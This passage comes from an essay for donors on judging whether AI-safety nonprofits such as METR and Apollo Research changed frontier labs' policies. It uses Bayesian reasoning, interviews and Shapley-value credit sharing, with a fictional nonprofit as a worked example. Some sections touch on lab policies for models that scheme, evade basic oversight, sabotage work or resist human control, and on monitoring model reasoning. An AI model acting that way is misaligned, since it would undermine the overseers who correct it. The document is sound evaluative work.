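Even so, this is very good evidence that outside reviewers changed a lab's work. OpenAI's model card lists specific changes the company made in response to the recommendations. Suppose a donor is 30% confident that METR's advice changed OpenAI's tests, and thinks there is a 70% chance OpenAI would publish such a list if the advice had changed them and a 10% chance if it hadn't. The donor's confidence should rise to 75%. METR's matching account, which gives a less flattering count, should raise it further.

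It is less certain that the review caused any individual change. OpenAI lists the additional training data on laboratory procedures as a response to the reviewers. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the paper METR reviewed in draft, gives a different reason. The first experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in procedures. Both explanations could be true if OpenAI's researchers noticed the weakness and then created the data when METR recommended it. But they might have been about to create the data anyway.

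OpenAI also counts a new test, TroubleshootingBench, among its responses. To build it, experts with PhDs wrote out more than 100 procedures they had used in the laboratory. OpenAI kept 52, and 12 experts answered questions about them to provide a human score for comparison. It seems unlikely that OpenAI did all this within the 14-business-day limit it had set for recommendations. A lab's list of responses can easily include work that was already under way.

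METR may also have been slightly ungenerous to OpenAI, crediting it with plots of additional computing for only one test. Wallace and colleagues also include plots for hacking. From one of these, they estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

METR made the least progress on the sixth recommendation, which is the most relevant to a release decision. METR had noticed that o3 already beat the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so OpenAI's judgement that such models were below "High" seemed to depend heavily on ProtocolQA. The standard for that test is unclear from the published documents. OpenAI calls 54% the "consensus expert baseline" in the model card, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same figure as the 80th percentile of expert accuracy. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered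 thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them.

There is no public evidence that the review changed OpenAI's conclusion or made anyone safer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received the recommendations and concluded that the model hadn't reached "High", and OpenAI released it. Fixing ProtocolQA made the model look less dangerous by lowering scores that had been too high. The correction was still worth making, but better tests can support a release as well as prevent one. A donor can credit METR with improving the evidence for this decision, but not with changing the decision.

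### A weak case: Apollo's unnamed lab

In its first-year report, dated 29 May 2024, Apollo Research (2024) listed "consulting on the deceptive alignment section of an AI lab's RSP" among its work with labs. Deceptive alignment usually means that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Apollo also asked for donations in the report.

This claim is more specific than many because it identifies a type of document and a section. But Apollo doesn't name the lab, describe the advice it gave or claim that the lab followed it. To trace the claim, a donor can look for a published policy that has a section on deceptive alignment and that a lab was plausibly drafting by May 2024.

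Google DeepMind's framework is a possible match. The first version, which Dragan and colleagues announced on 17 May 2024, didn't cover deceptive alignment, but they expected to add other dangers. The second version, dated 4 February 2025, has a section titled "Deceptive alignment".

Google DeepMind sets two thresholds for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the lab can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. The lab would then use an automated monitor to read the model's reasoning. A model reaches the second when such monitoring is no longer enough. Google DeepMind left the response to that as future work.

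Some of this resembles what Apollo was working on. In May 2024, Apollo was building tests for situational awareness and instrumental deceptive reasoning. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), published less than two months before Google DeepMind's second version, recommended monitoring the reasoning of the most capable models for signs of scheming. It also listed Google DeepMind among the labs whose partnerships with Apollo had expanded.

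But this is only weak evidence. Many researchers who worry about deceptive models use the same vocabulary, and reading a model's reasoning is a fairly obvious safeguard. Google DeepMind also had its own safety researchers. Google DeepMind (2025) credited work with experts in industry, academia and government when it announced the second version, but did not name them in that passage. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo among the outside experts who tested its models, including Gemini 3. But testing a model is different from advising on a policy, and this statement came a year and a half after Apollo's claim.

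The available documents don't show which lab Apollo meant in its first report. Its second report is vaguer, mentioning only that Apollo was advising frontier AI companies "on their safety frameworks". The lab could have been OpenAI or Anthropic, or one that dropped the section before publication or gave it another title.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 25% chance that Google DeepMind is the unnamed lab. The donor also thinks a section with this title would appear in the next version of DeepMind's framework 60% of the time if DeepMind was the lab, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. Finding the section raises the 25% to 50%. Even if the donor were certain that DeepMind was the lab, they would know only that Apollo had given advice, not whether its advice led to the section. An acknowledgement of Apollo's help with the framework wouldn't show that either, unless it mentioned this section.

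The section soon changed. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described it as an "exploratory approach" and added further protocols for models that might resist human control. Anyone who credits Apollo with the section would also need to check how much of it remains.

The donor should therefore treat Apollo's statement as evidence that a lab wanted its opinion, but give it very little weight as evidence of influence. Even if Apollo can't name the lab, it could easily tell a donor whether the lab ever published the section, in which year, and whether the published text contains anything Apollo proposed.

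### Asking people at the lab

British universities have to support similar claims for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps determine their public funding. They must submit case studies of research that had an effect outside academia. The research must have made a distinct and material contribution, without which the effect would have been smaller or wouldn't have happened. Each case study lists sources that could corroborate it, which may include people who used the research.

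A donor could ask a nonprofit for the same kind of list, with a document or a contact for every claim. But universities choose their own contacts, and a nonprofit would naturally choose the people at the lab who liked its work best, so the donor should find some of the interviewees independently.

| Whom to ask | What they may know | How they may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who made the decision | Which options the lab considered, and what settled the matter | They may credit their own judgement, or not know where an idea came from |
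| Someone who drafted the text or ran the tests | What earlier versions contained, and who suggested each change | They may be friends with the nonprofit's staff |
| A sceptic who opposed the change or thought the review was a waste of time | The strongest case that it made no difference | They may belittle advice they disliked |
| A former employee | Much of the above, perhaps with more freedom to discuss it | They may have a grievance, an old promise of secrecy or outdated knowledge |

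Published credits can help a donor find people to ask. For gpt-oss, a donor could approach Eric Wallace and Olivia Watkins, the paper's first two authors. The paper also credits Lama Ahmad and Cedric Whitney with coordinating external feedback, so they probably know which reviewer suggested what. A member of the Safety Advisory Group could explain whether any of the suggestions affected the decision to release the model.

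When asked directly whether an organisation was helpful, people tend to say yes. Julia Coffman and Ehren Reed describe a way to avoid this in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, a guide to judging political campaigns. In a "bellwether" interview, the evaluator talks to influential people without telling them beforehand exactly which issue the evaluation concerns, and notes whether they bring it up themselves. An interviewer at a lab can likewise withhold the nonprofit's name and note whether the interviewee mentions it.

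For the ProtocolQA changes, the questions might run in this order:

1. How did OpenAI decide which biology tests to run on gpt-oss?
2. What did the plan look like in the first draft?
3. Who first raised doubts about ProtocolQA, and when?
4. Did anyone argue against the changes?
5. What would OpenAI have done if nobody outside had commented?
6. What part did METR play?

The interviewer should explain at the start that a funder will see the answers, but needn't name the nonprofit the funder has in mind until the last question. If the interviewee credits METR before then, the answer is much stronger evidence. Suppose a drafter would mention METR unprompted 60% of the time if it had caused the change and 15% of the time if it hadn't. A funder who thought there was a 30% chance that METR caused the change should raise that to 63% after an unprompted mention. If the drafter only agrees after hearing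 METR's name, the figures might be 90% and 60%, and the funder should go from 30% to only 39%.

Interviews with several people from the same team may provide little more evidence than a single interview, because colleagues settle on a shared story. Agreement between a supporter and a sceptic is more convincing. If the sceptic thinks the advice was bad but accepts that the lab followed it, the claim of influence is well supported, whether or not the donor thinks the advice was good.

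The interviewer should also ask for something written at the time, such as a dated draft, a comment on a document or a note of a meeting. If the material is confidential, it may be enough for the lab to confirm that a test was missing from the draft on one date and present on another. Nobody should press staff to break their employer's rules to help a donor, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. It is better to ask the lab for permission and record a refusal as a gap in the evidence rather than a point against the nonprofit.

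Testimony from present or former lab staff about an organisation's effect on the lab is most useful when they describe what they saw from inside. Holden Karnofsky is an important witness on RSPs, but his account is only partly an inside one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes helping METR develop the idea and pitch it, which supports the view that METR took the idea to labs. But because he was helping to make the pitch, he is closer to a witness for METR on this point. To learn how Anthropic received the pitch, a donor would have to ask someone who was already working there.

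A donor who can't trace one of a nonprofit's claims may still learn about its reliability by checking several others. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that evaluating advocacy takes trained judgement, and that funders should focus more on the quality of advocates than on the results of single campaigns. Five modest claims that lab staff confirm would be better evidence of a nonprofit's reliability than one dramatic claim that nobody can check.

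### When a lab praises its reviewers

OpenAI wrote that the changes it made after the gpt-oss review "strengthened our evaluation process". Anthropic commented on METR's review of its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, and METR reprinted the comment in a progress report that asked for donations. Both statements may be sincere, but public praise like this is a poor measure of influence for several reasons.

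The lab decides which reviews to praise, and the nonprofit then decides which of that praise to pass on. In both of these cases, the outcome also suited the lab. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below its "High" threshold, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low. Thanking reviewers makes a favourable conclusion look more credible, so a lab has a reason to praise them even if the review changed nothing.

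Labs also tend to praise reviewers for things that are comfortable to admit. A lab will more readily announce that a reviewer made its report clearer than that a reviewer caught it misunderstanding its own model, although the latter would be better evidence of influence. METR gives an example of the latter in its account of the sabotage review, where it says its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. This is METR's version, but it is specific enough that a donor could ask Anthropic whether it is accurate and what Anthropic did about the problem.

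A lab's documents and staff can also understate an organisation's influence, so a lack of praise is weak evidence against it. Lawyers may remove an acknowledgement because it implies that the first version was careless, and staff may forget who suggested an idea after working on it for months. OpenAI's model card doesn't divide the credit between METR, SecureBio and Kang, so a donor who read only that document wouldn't know that METR made most of the recommendations.

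Reviews that a lab had reason to dislike offer a better test. In May 2026, METR wrote a critical review of Anthropic's section on automated AI research, and on 5 November it published a review of the same section in Anthropic's August report. A donor can list the objections from May, check which passages Anthropic changed in August, and see in the November review which objections METR still held. The donor would then only need to ask someone at Anthropic why the company made each change.

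## Dividing credit and estimating the size of the effect

A nonprofit can prove that it influenced a lab and still have to share the credit. At least five parties have publicly claimed some credit for frontier safety policies. METR, Anthropic and the UK government have each described their own part in spreading them, as has Holden Karnofsky in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes related work funded by Open Philanthropy, which Berger runs.

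| Claimant | Public claim | Policies it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| METR | It prototyped the approach, and many developers have since adopted policies built on it | All twelve, on a generous count |
| Anthropic | Its RSP encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and the principles behind such policies helped inform rules in California, New York and the EU | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, which it names |
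| UK government | It and South Korea "secured commitment" from 16 companies in May 2024 | Any later policy by one of the 16 |
| Karnofsky | He worked with METR to develop and pitch the idea | The same ones as METR |
| Berger | Open Philanthropy supported industry self-governance, and paid for tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use | None in particular, though the tests cover dangers that the policies address |

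All five claims can be true at once. Amazon, for instance, published its policy after signing the Seoul commitments. It may have used METR's idea, followed Anthropic's example and kept a promise to two governments. If all three were necessary for Amazon to have a policy, then METR, Anthropic and the governments can each truthfully say that they made the difference. A donor who adds up their claims will count one policy three times.

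Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. This claim is less well supported for Google DeepMind, which took eight months and whose timing may be better explained by the Seoul summit than by Anthropic's example. Anthropic published before the other 11 companies, but that doesn't show it influenced them, because all 12 may have been responding to the same pressure at different speeds.

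Claims also overlap because people change jobs. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported in its May newsletter that Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, was taking three months' leave to research safety standards that labs might adopt. He went on to work with METR and then Anthropic, so three organisations could claim parts of his work.

A funder and its grantee can also count the same result. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, so the British government could claim a share of METR's achievements as well as its own. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy's grants database generally leaves out money it advises on for other donors, partly to avoid taking "undue credit". This keeps two funders from counting the same money, but a funder and its grantee could still both take credit for the same policy.

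### Two ways to measure credit

An organisation's counterfactual credit is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without it. Without the organisation, others might have acted differently, for example by taking over its work. Each party's credit is measured against a different imagined world, so the separate figures can all be correct, but there is no reason to expect them to add up to the value of the change.

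Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a measure that does add up. The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, imagines the parties joining one at a time. It records how much each party adds when it joins, and averages this over every possible order:

Shapley value of a party = average over all orders of (value just after it joins − value just before).

Suppose a lab adopts a policy worth 1 unit, and would not have done so without all three of a nonprofit's design, another lab's example and a government's request. The three parties can join in six orders. The lab adopts the policy only once all three have joined, so whoever joins last adds the whole unit. Each party is last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley share of 1/3. By the counterfactual measure, each has 100% of the credit, which adds up to 300%.

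Now suppose the lab needs both a design that only nonprofit A can supply and government pressure that either B or C could supply alone.

| Order of joining | Who completes the change |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

The nonprofit completes the change in four of the six possible orders and each government in one, so the Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The nonprofit's counterfactual credit is 100%, because there would be no policy without it. Each government's is zero, because the other government's pressure would have been enough. This time the counterfactual figures happen to add up to 100%, but none of the credit goes to the governments' pressure, even though the lab would have done nothing without it.

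The same arithmetic applies to hiring. If an organisation has one post and two equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle, Sempere calculates that two-thirds of the value goes to the organisation and a sixth to each applicant. With three applicants, the organisation's share rises to three-quarters and each applicant's falls to a twelfth. This is another reason to give a nonprofit less credit for placing someone at a lab that had several good candidates.

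Parties can also be partly replaceable. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. The counterfactual credits are $1.2 million and $400,000, which add up to more than the $1.4 million spent on nets. The Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000. The Against Malaria Foundation gets some, but not all, of the credit for attracting the Gates Foundation's money.

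### Which measure a donor should use

Sempere mainly argues that donors who each try to maximise their counterfactual credit can do less good together. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund one project worth 15 units of value, or each fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project needs both donations, so if they choose it, each donor can claim credit for all 15 units. Neither has a reason to switch alone, because the other's $1,000 would then achieve nothing. Yet two separate projects would have produced 20 units in total. The Shapley value credits each donor with 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so it favours the separate projects.

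He also points out that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and the credit for two separate results is the sum of the credit for each. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls it the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate.

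Some people dispute using the Shapley value to guide decisions. Suppose one of the two donors has already paid $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. The other can now add 15 units by joining or 10 by going elsewhere. A donor who still compared the original shares, 7.5 and 10, would go elsewhere and add 5 fewer units. Defenders reply that this misapplies the measure, because the money already spent is part of the situation and only one party still has a decision to make. With a single party, the Shapley value and the counterfactual measure are identical. Some add that a large funder rarely faces a fixed situation, since others watch it and adjust their own giving the following year.

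Critics also worry that Shapley values give too much credit for work that somebody else is about to do. Suppose a donor can fund either an evaluation worth 3 units, which another funder is 99.9% certain to pay for otherwise, or one worth 1 unit that nobody else will fund. If the donor and the other funder count as interchangeable, the donor's Shapley share is 1.5 units for the first evaluation and 1 unit for the second, so the first looks better. But funding the first would add only 0.003 units on average, compared with 1 unit for the second.

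Each measure seems right for a different purpose. The Shapley value suits a donor who is rewarding past work. If a fund used it to divide a $900,000 prize for the policy that needed A and either B or C, A would get $600,000, and B and C would get $150,000 each. If the fund paid by counterfactual credit instead, B and C would get nothing, and next time each might leave the work to the other. In the case where all three were necessary, a fund that paid each its full counterfactual credit would spend three times what the policy was worth.

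A donor choosing the next grant should instead compare the world with the grant to the world without it, allowing for how other funders and organisations would respond. The donor wants the money to change what happens, so a fair share of the credit for something that would have happened anyway shouldn't count. Donors can often solve Sempere's coordination problem by talking to each other and choosing their grants jointly, based on what their combined money would achieve under each plan.

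Shapley shares also depend on whom the donor counts as a party. Counting the lab as a fourth necessary party in the first example reduces every share from 1/3 to 1/4. If the nonprofit then split into two bodies that were both necessary, each would get 1/5, raising their combined share from 1/4 to 2/5. In an example invented by Sempere, a charity that reminds Indian parents to vaccinate their children gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten necessary agencies. A donor should choose the list of parties before comparing nonprofits and use the same list for all of them.

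Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, raise a more practical objection. They accept that the Shapley value is in principle the right tool for results that arrive all at once, as when two farmers lift a rock that neither could move alone. But calculating it requires knowing what every combination of parties would have achieved, and for most social change nobody knows how many people or organisations are needed to reach the tipping point.

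Influence on a lab often works this way. Five meetings may achieve nothing and the sixth may settle the matter. To divide credit among three parties, a donor has to judge what each of seven combinations would have achieved, although only one of them actually happened; with five parties there are 31. Nobody has good evidence of what METR and the British government would have achieved without Anthropic, for example. A donor can still reason from simple cases such as the two above, but should report a share as "between a sixth and a half" rather than 34%. The counterfactual measure is easier to estimate, though still hard, because the donor only has to imagine what would have happened without each organisation in turn.

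### Credit for bringing a change forward

Both measures can mislead when a change was coming anyway. Sempere uses the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Neither gets counterfactual credit if the other would have invented it anyway, and Sempere gives each a Shapley share of one half. Neither figure accounts for how long the world would have waited for the second invention. If Leibniz's version would have arrived ten years after Newton's, then Newton's contribution was to make calculus available ten years earlier. That is worth much more than the zero he gets in counterfactual credit, and much less than the half of calculus's total value he gets as a Shapley share.

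A donor can treat a lab's policy in the same way:

credit = months gained × value of each month.

Suppose that without ARC Evals and Anthropic, OpenAI would have published its Preparedness Framework at the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024 instead of in December 2023. ARC Evals, Anthropic and anyone else who pressed OpenAI then brought publication forward by about five months. They share credit for the value of those five months, not for the value of every safeguard OpenAI has adopted under the framework since.

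Deadlines help in estimating how much sooner a company acted because of a nonprofit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, leading developers without published safety frameworks would publish them before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A nonprofit that helped one of them publish in November 2024 gained only three months if the company would otherwise have met the deadline. But at least eight of the 20 signatories missed it by ten months or more. Suppose a donor thinks the company had a 60% chance of meeting the deadline without help and a 40% chance of publishing two or more years late, which the donor counts as 24 months. The average gain is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 24, or about 11 months. Most of that gain comes from the chance that the company would have missed the deadline, so the donor should investigate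 how likely that was and how late the company would have been.

An early start is worth less if the policy also ends early. Anthropic's promise to pause, for instance, lasted 29 months. If it would otherwise have started a year later and ended on the same date, starting early added 12 months. But if it would have lasted 29 months whenever it started, starting early only moved it to a period when models were less dangerous, which could even have made it less valuable.

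### A complete estimate

Lantern, a fictional nonprofit, says it persuaded a lab to test new models for signs of sabotage before staff use them widely. Another nonprofit and a government institute pressed for the same change, and the donor thinks all three organisations were necessary. Lantern spent $100,000 on the work. The donor measures value in units of $10,000 spent on its best alternative, so a result worth 12 units is as good as $120,000 spent there.

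The estimate multiplies five inputs:

- **Probability of influence:** 60%. This is the donor's confidence, after weighing the evidence with likelihood ratios, that the three organisations brought the change forward and that Lantern was one of the causes.
- **Share:** 1/3, Lantern's Shapley share of what the three achieved.
- **Months gained:** 12, by all three organisations together.
- **Fidelity:** 50%. The lab's actual conduct delivers half the benefit of doing the tests properly and acting on the results.
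- **Value if faithful:** 10 units for each month in which the lab does everything it promised.

The result is 0.6 × 1/3 × 12 × 0.5 × 10 = 12 units, slightly more than the 10 units that Lantern spent.

The share has to be a share of the same effect that the months measure. If the donor had asked how much later the change would have come if only Lantern had been absent, the answer would already be Lantern's own contribution, and multiplying it by 1/3 would discount that contribution twice.

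All of these figures are guesses, so the donor should see how much the result changes when each one is varied on its own.

| Input | Middle guess | Low to high | Result in units, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of influence | 60% | 30% to 80% | 6 to 16 |
| Share | 1/3 | 1/6 to 1/2 | 6 to 18 |
| Months gained | 12 | 3 to 24 | 3 to 24 |
| Fidelity | 50% | 10% to 80% | 2.4 to 19.2 |
| Value if faithful | 10 | 1 to 50 | 1.2 to 60 |

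We multiply the inputs, so the one with the widest proportional range affects the result most. The value of a month of proper testing has the widest, at fiftyfold. Months gained and fidelity each range eightfold. The probability of influence and the share of credit, which nonprofits and their critics argue about most, each change the result by a factor of three or less.

Evidence of influence still matters. Someone who had read only Lantern's website might need a range that starts at 5%, while the donor in this example has gathered enough evidence to narrow the probability to between 30% and 80%. But once a donor has narrowed the range this far, another interview about who persuaded whom will probably help less than finding out whether the lab runs the tests. Value is the most uncertain input, but a donor can't learn much about it by studying Lantern. It depends on how likely AI models are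 to commit sabotage and how much harm they would do, so the donor will need much the same estimate for every organisation that works on the problem.

A wide range also makes the middle guess a poor guide to the average. If the donor thinks values of 1, 10 and 50 are equally likely, the average is about 20, and the estimate doubles to 24 units. Most of those 24 units come from the one-in-three chance that the tests are worth 50 units a month. A donor who accepts the higher figure should be able to explain why a value of 50 is that likely, because almost any project can look worthwhile if you add a small chance of an enormous benefit.

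Multiplying the middle guesses also assumes that the inputs are unrelated, and they often aren't. A lab may follow an easy change faithfully, but would probably have made it soon anyway. A difficult change may come years early and then be the first thing the lab drops. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, with 3 months gained and 90% fidelity for the easy change, and 24 months and 20% for the difficult one. The average of the two products is 3.75 months of faithful conduct. Averaging the months and the fidelity separately and then multiplying gives about 7.4, nearly twice as much. It is safer to work through two or three complete accounts of what happened than to choose each input separately.

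The same figures lead to a different answer if Lantern asks for another $100,000 to do similar work at a second lab. Suppose the other two organisations will take part with or without Lantern, and the project has a 60% chance of success with Lantern and none without it. Lantern's counterfactual credit is the whole expected gain, 0.6 × 12 × 0.5 × 10 = 36 units. But if there is a 75% chance that another funder would pay for Lantern's work, this donor's grant adds only a quarter of that, or 9 units. The donor could reasonably conclude that Lantern's past work was worth more than it cost and still give the next $100,000 to someone else.

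### If the change might do harm

A badly kept promise may be worse than no promise if it gives false assurance, but the estimate so far assumes it is only less useful than a well-kept one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that if a safety measure is burdensome and achieves little, the people who implement it may follow its letter rather than its spirit, and may turn against safety work in general.

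Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* uses "sign uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether a goal would help or harm. It says this doubt can dramatically reduce the expected value of pursuing a goal, often by enough that Open Philanthropy does not prioritise it.

The donor can include this by subtracting the harm that false reassurance does. Suppose a month of complete non-compliance would cost 6 units, and the harm shrinks in proportion as fidelity rises:

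value of a month = fidelity × 10 − (1 − fidelity) × 6.

At 50% fidelity, each month is worth 5 − 3 = 2 units instead of 5, so Lantern's credit falls from 12 units to 4.8, which is less than half of what it spent.

| Fidelity | Lantern's credit without the harm | Lantern's credit with the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | −10.6 |
| 50% | 12 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 19.2 | 16.3 |

Lantern now does harm if fidelity is below 37.5%, and a larger share or more months gained would then make the result worse. It needs fidelity of about 64% to earn back its costs.

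Responsibility for harm should be divided too. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, with the first release doing all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so by the counterfactual measure nobody is responsible. The Shapley value gives each person responsibility for a tenth of the damage. If several nonprofits endorse a lab's empty policy, each could likewise tell its donors that the lab would have found another partner. A donor who gives Lantern a third of the credit if the policy works should give it a third of the blame if the policy does harm.
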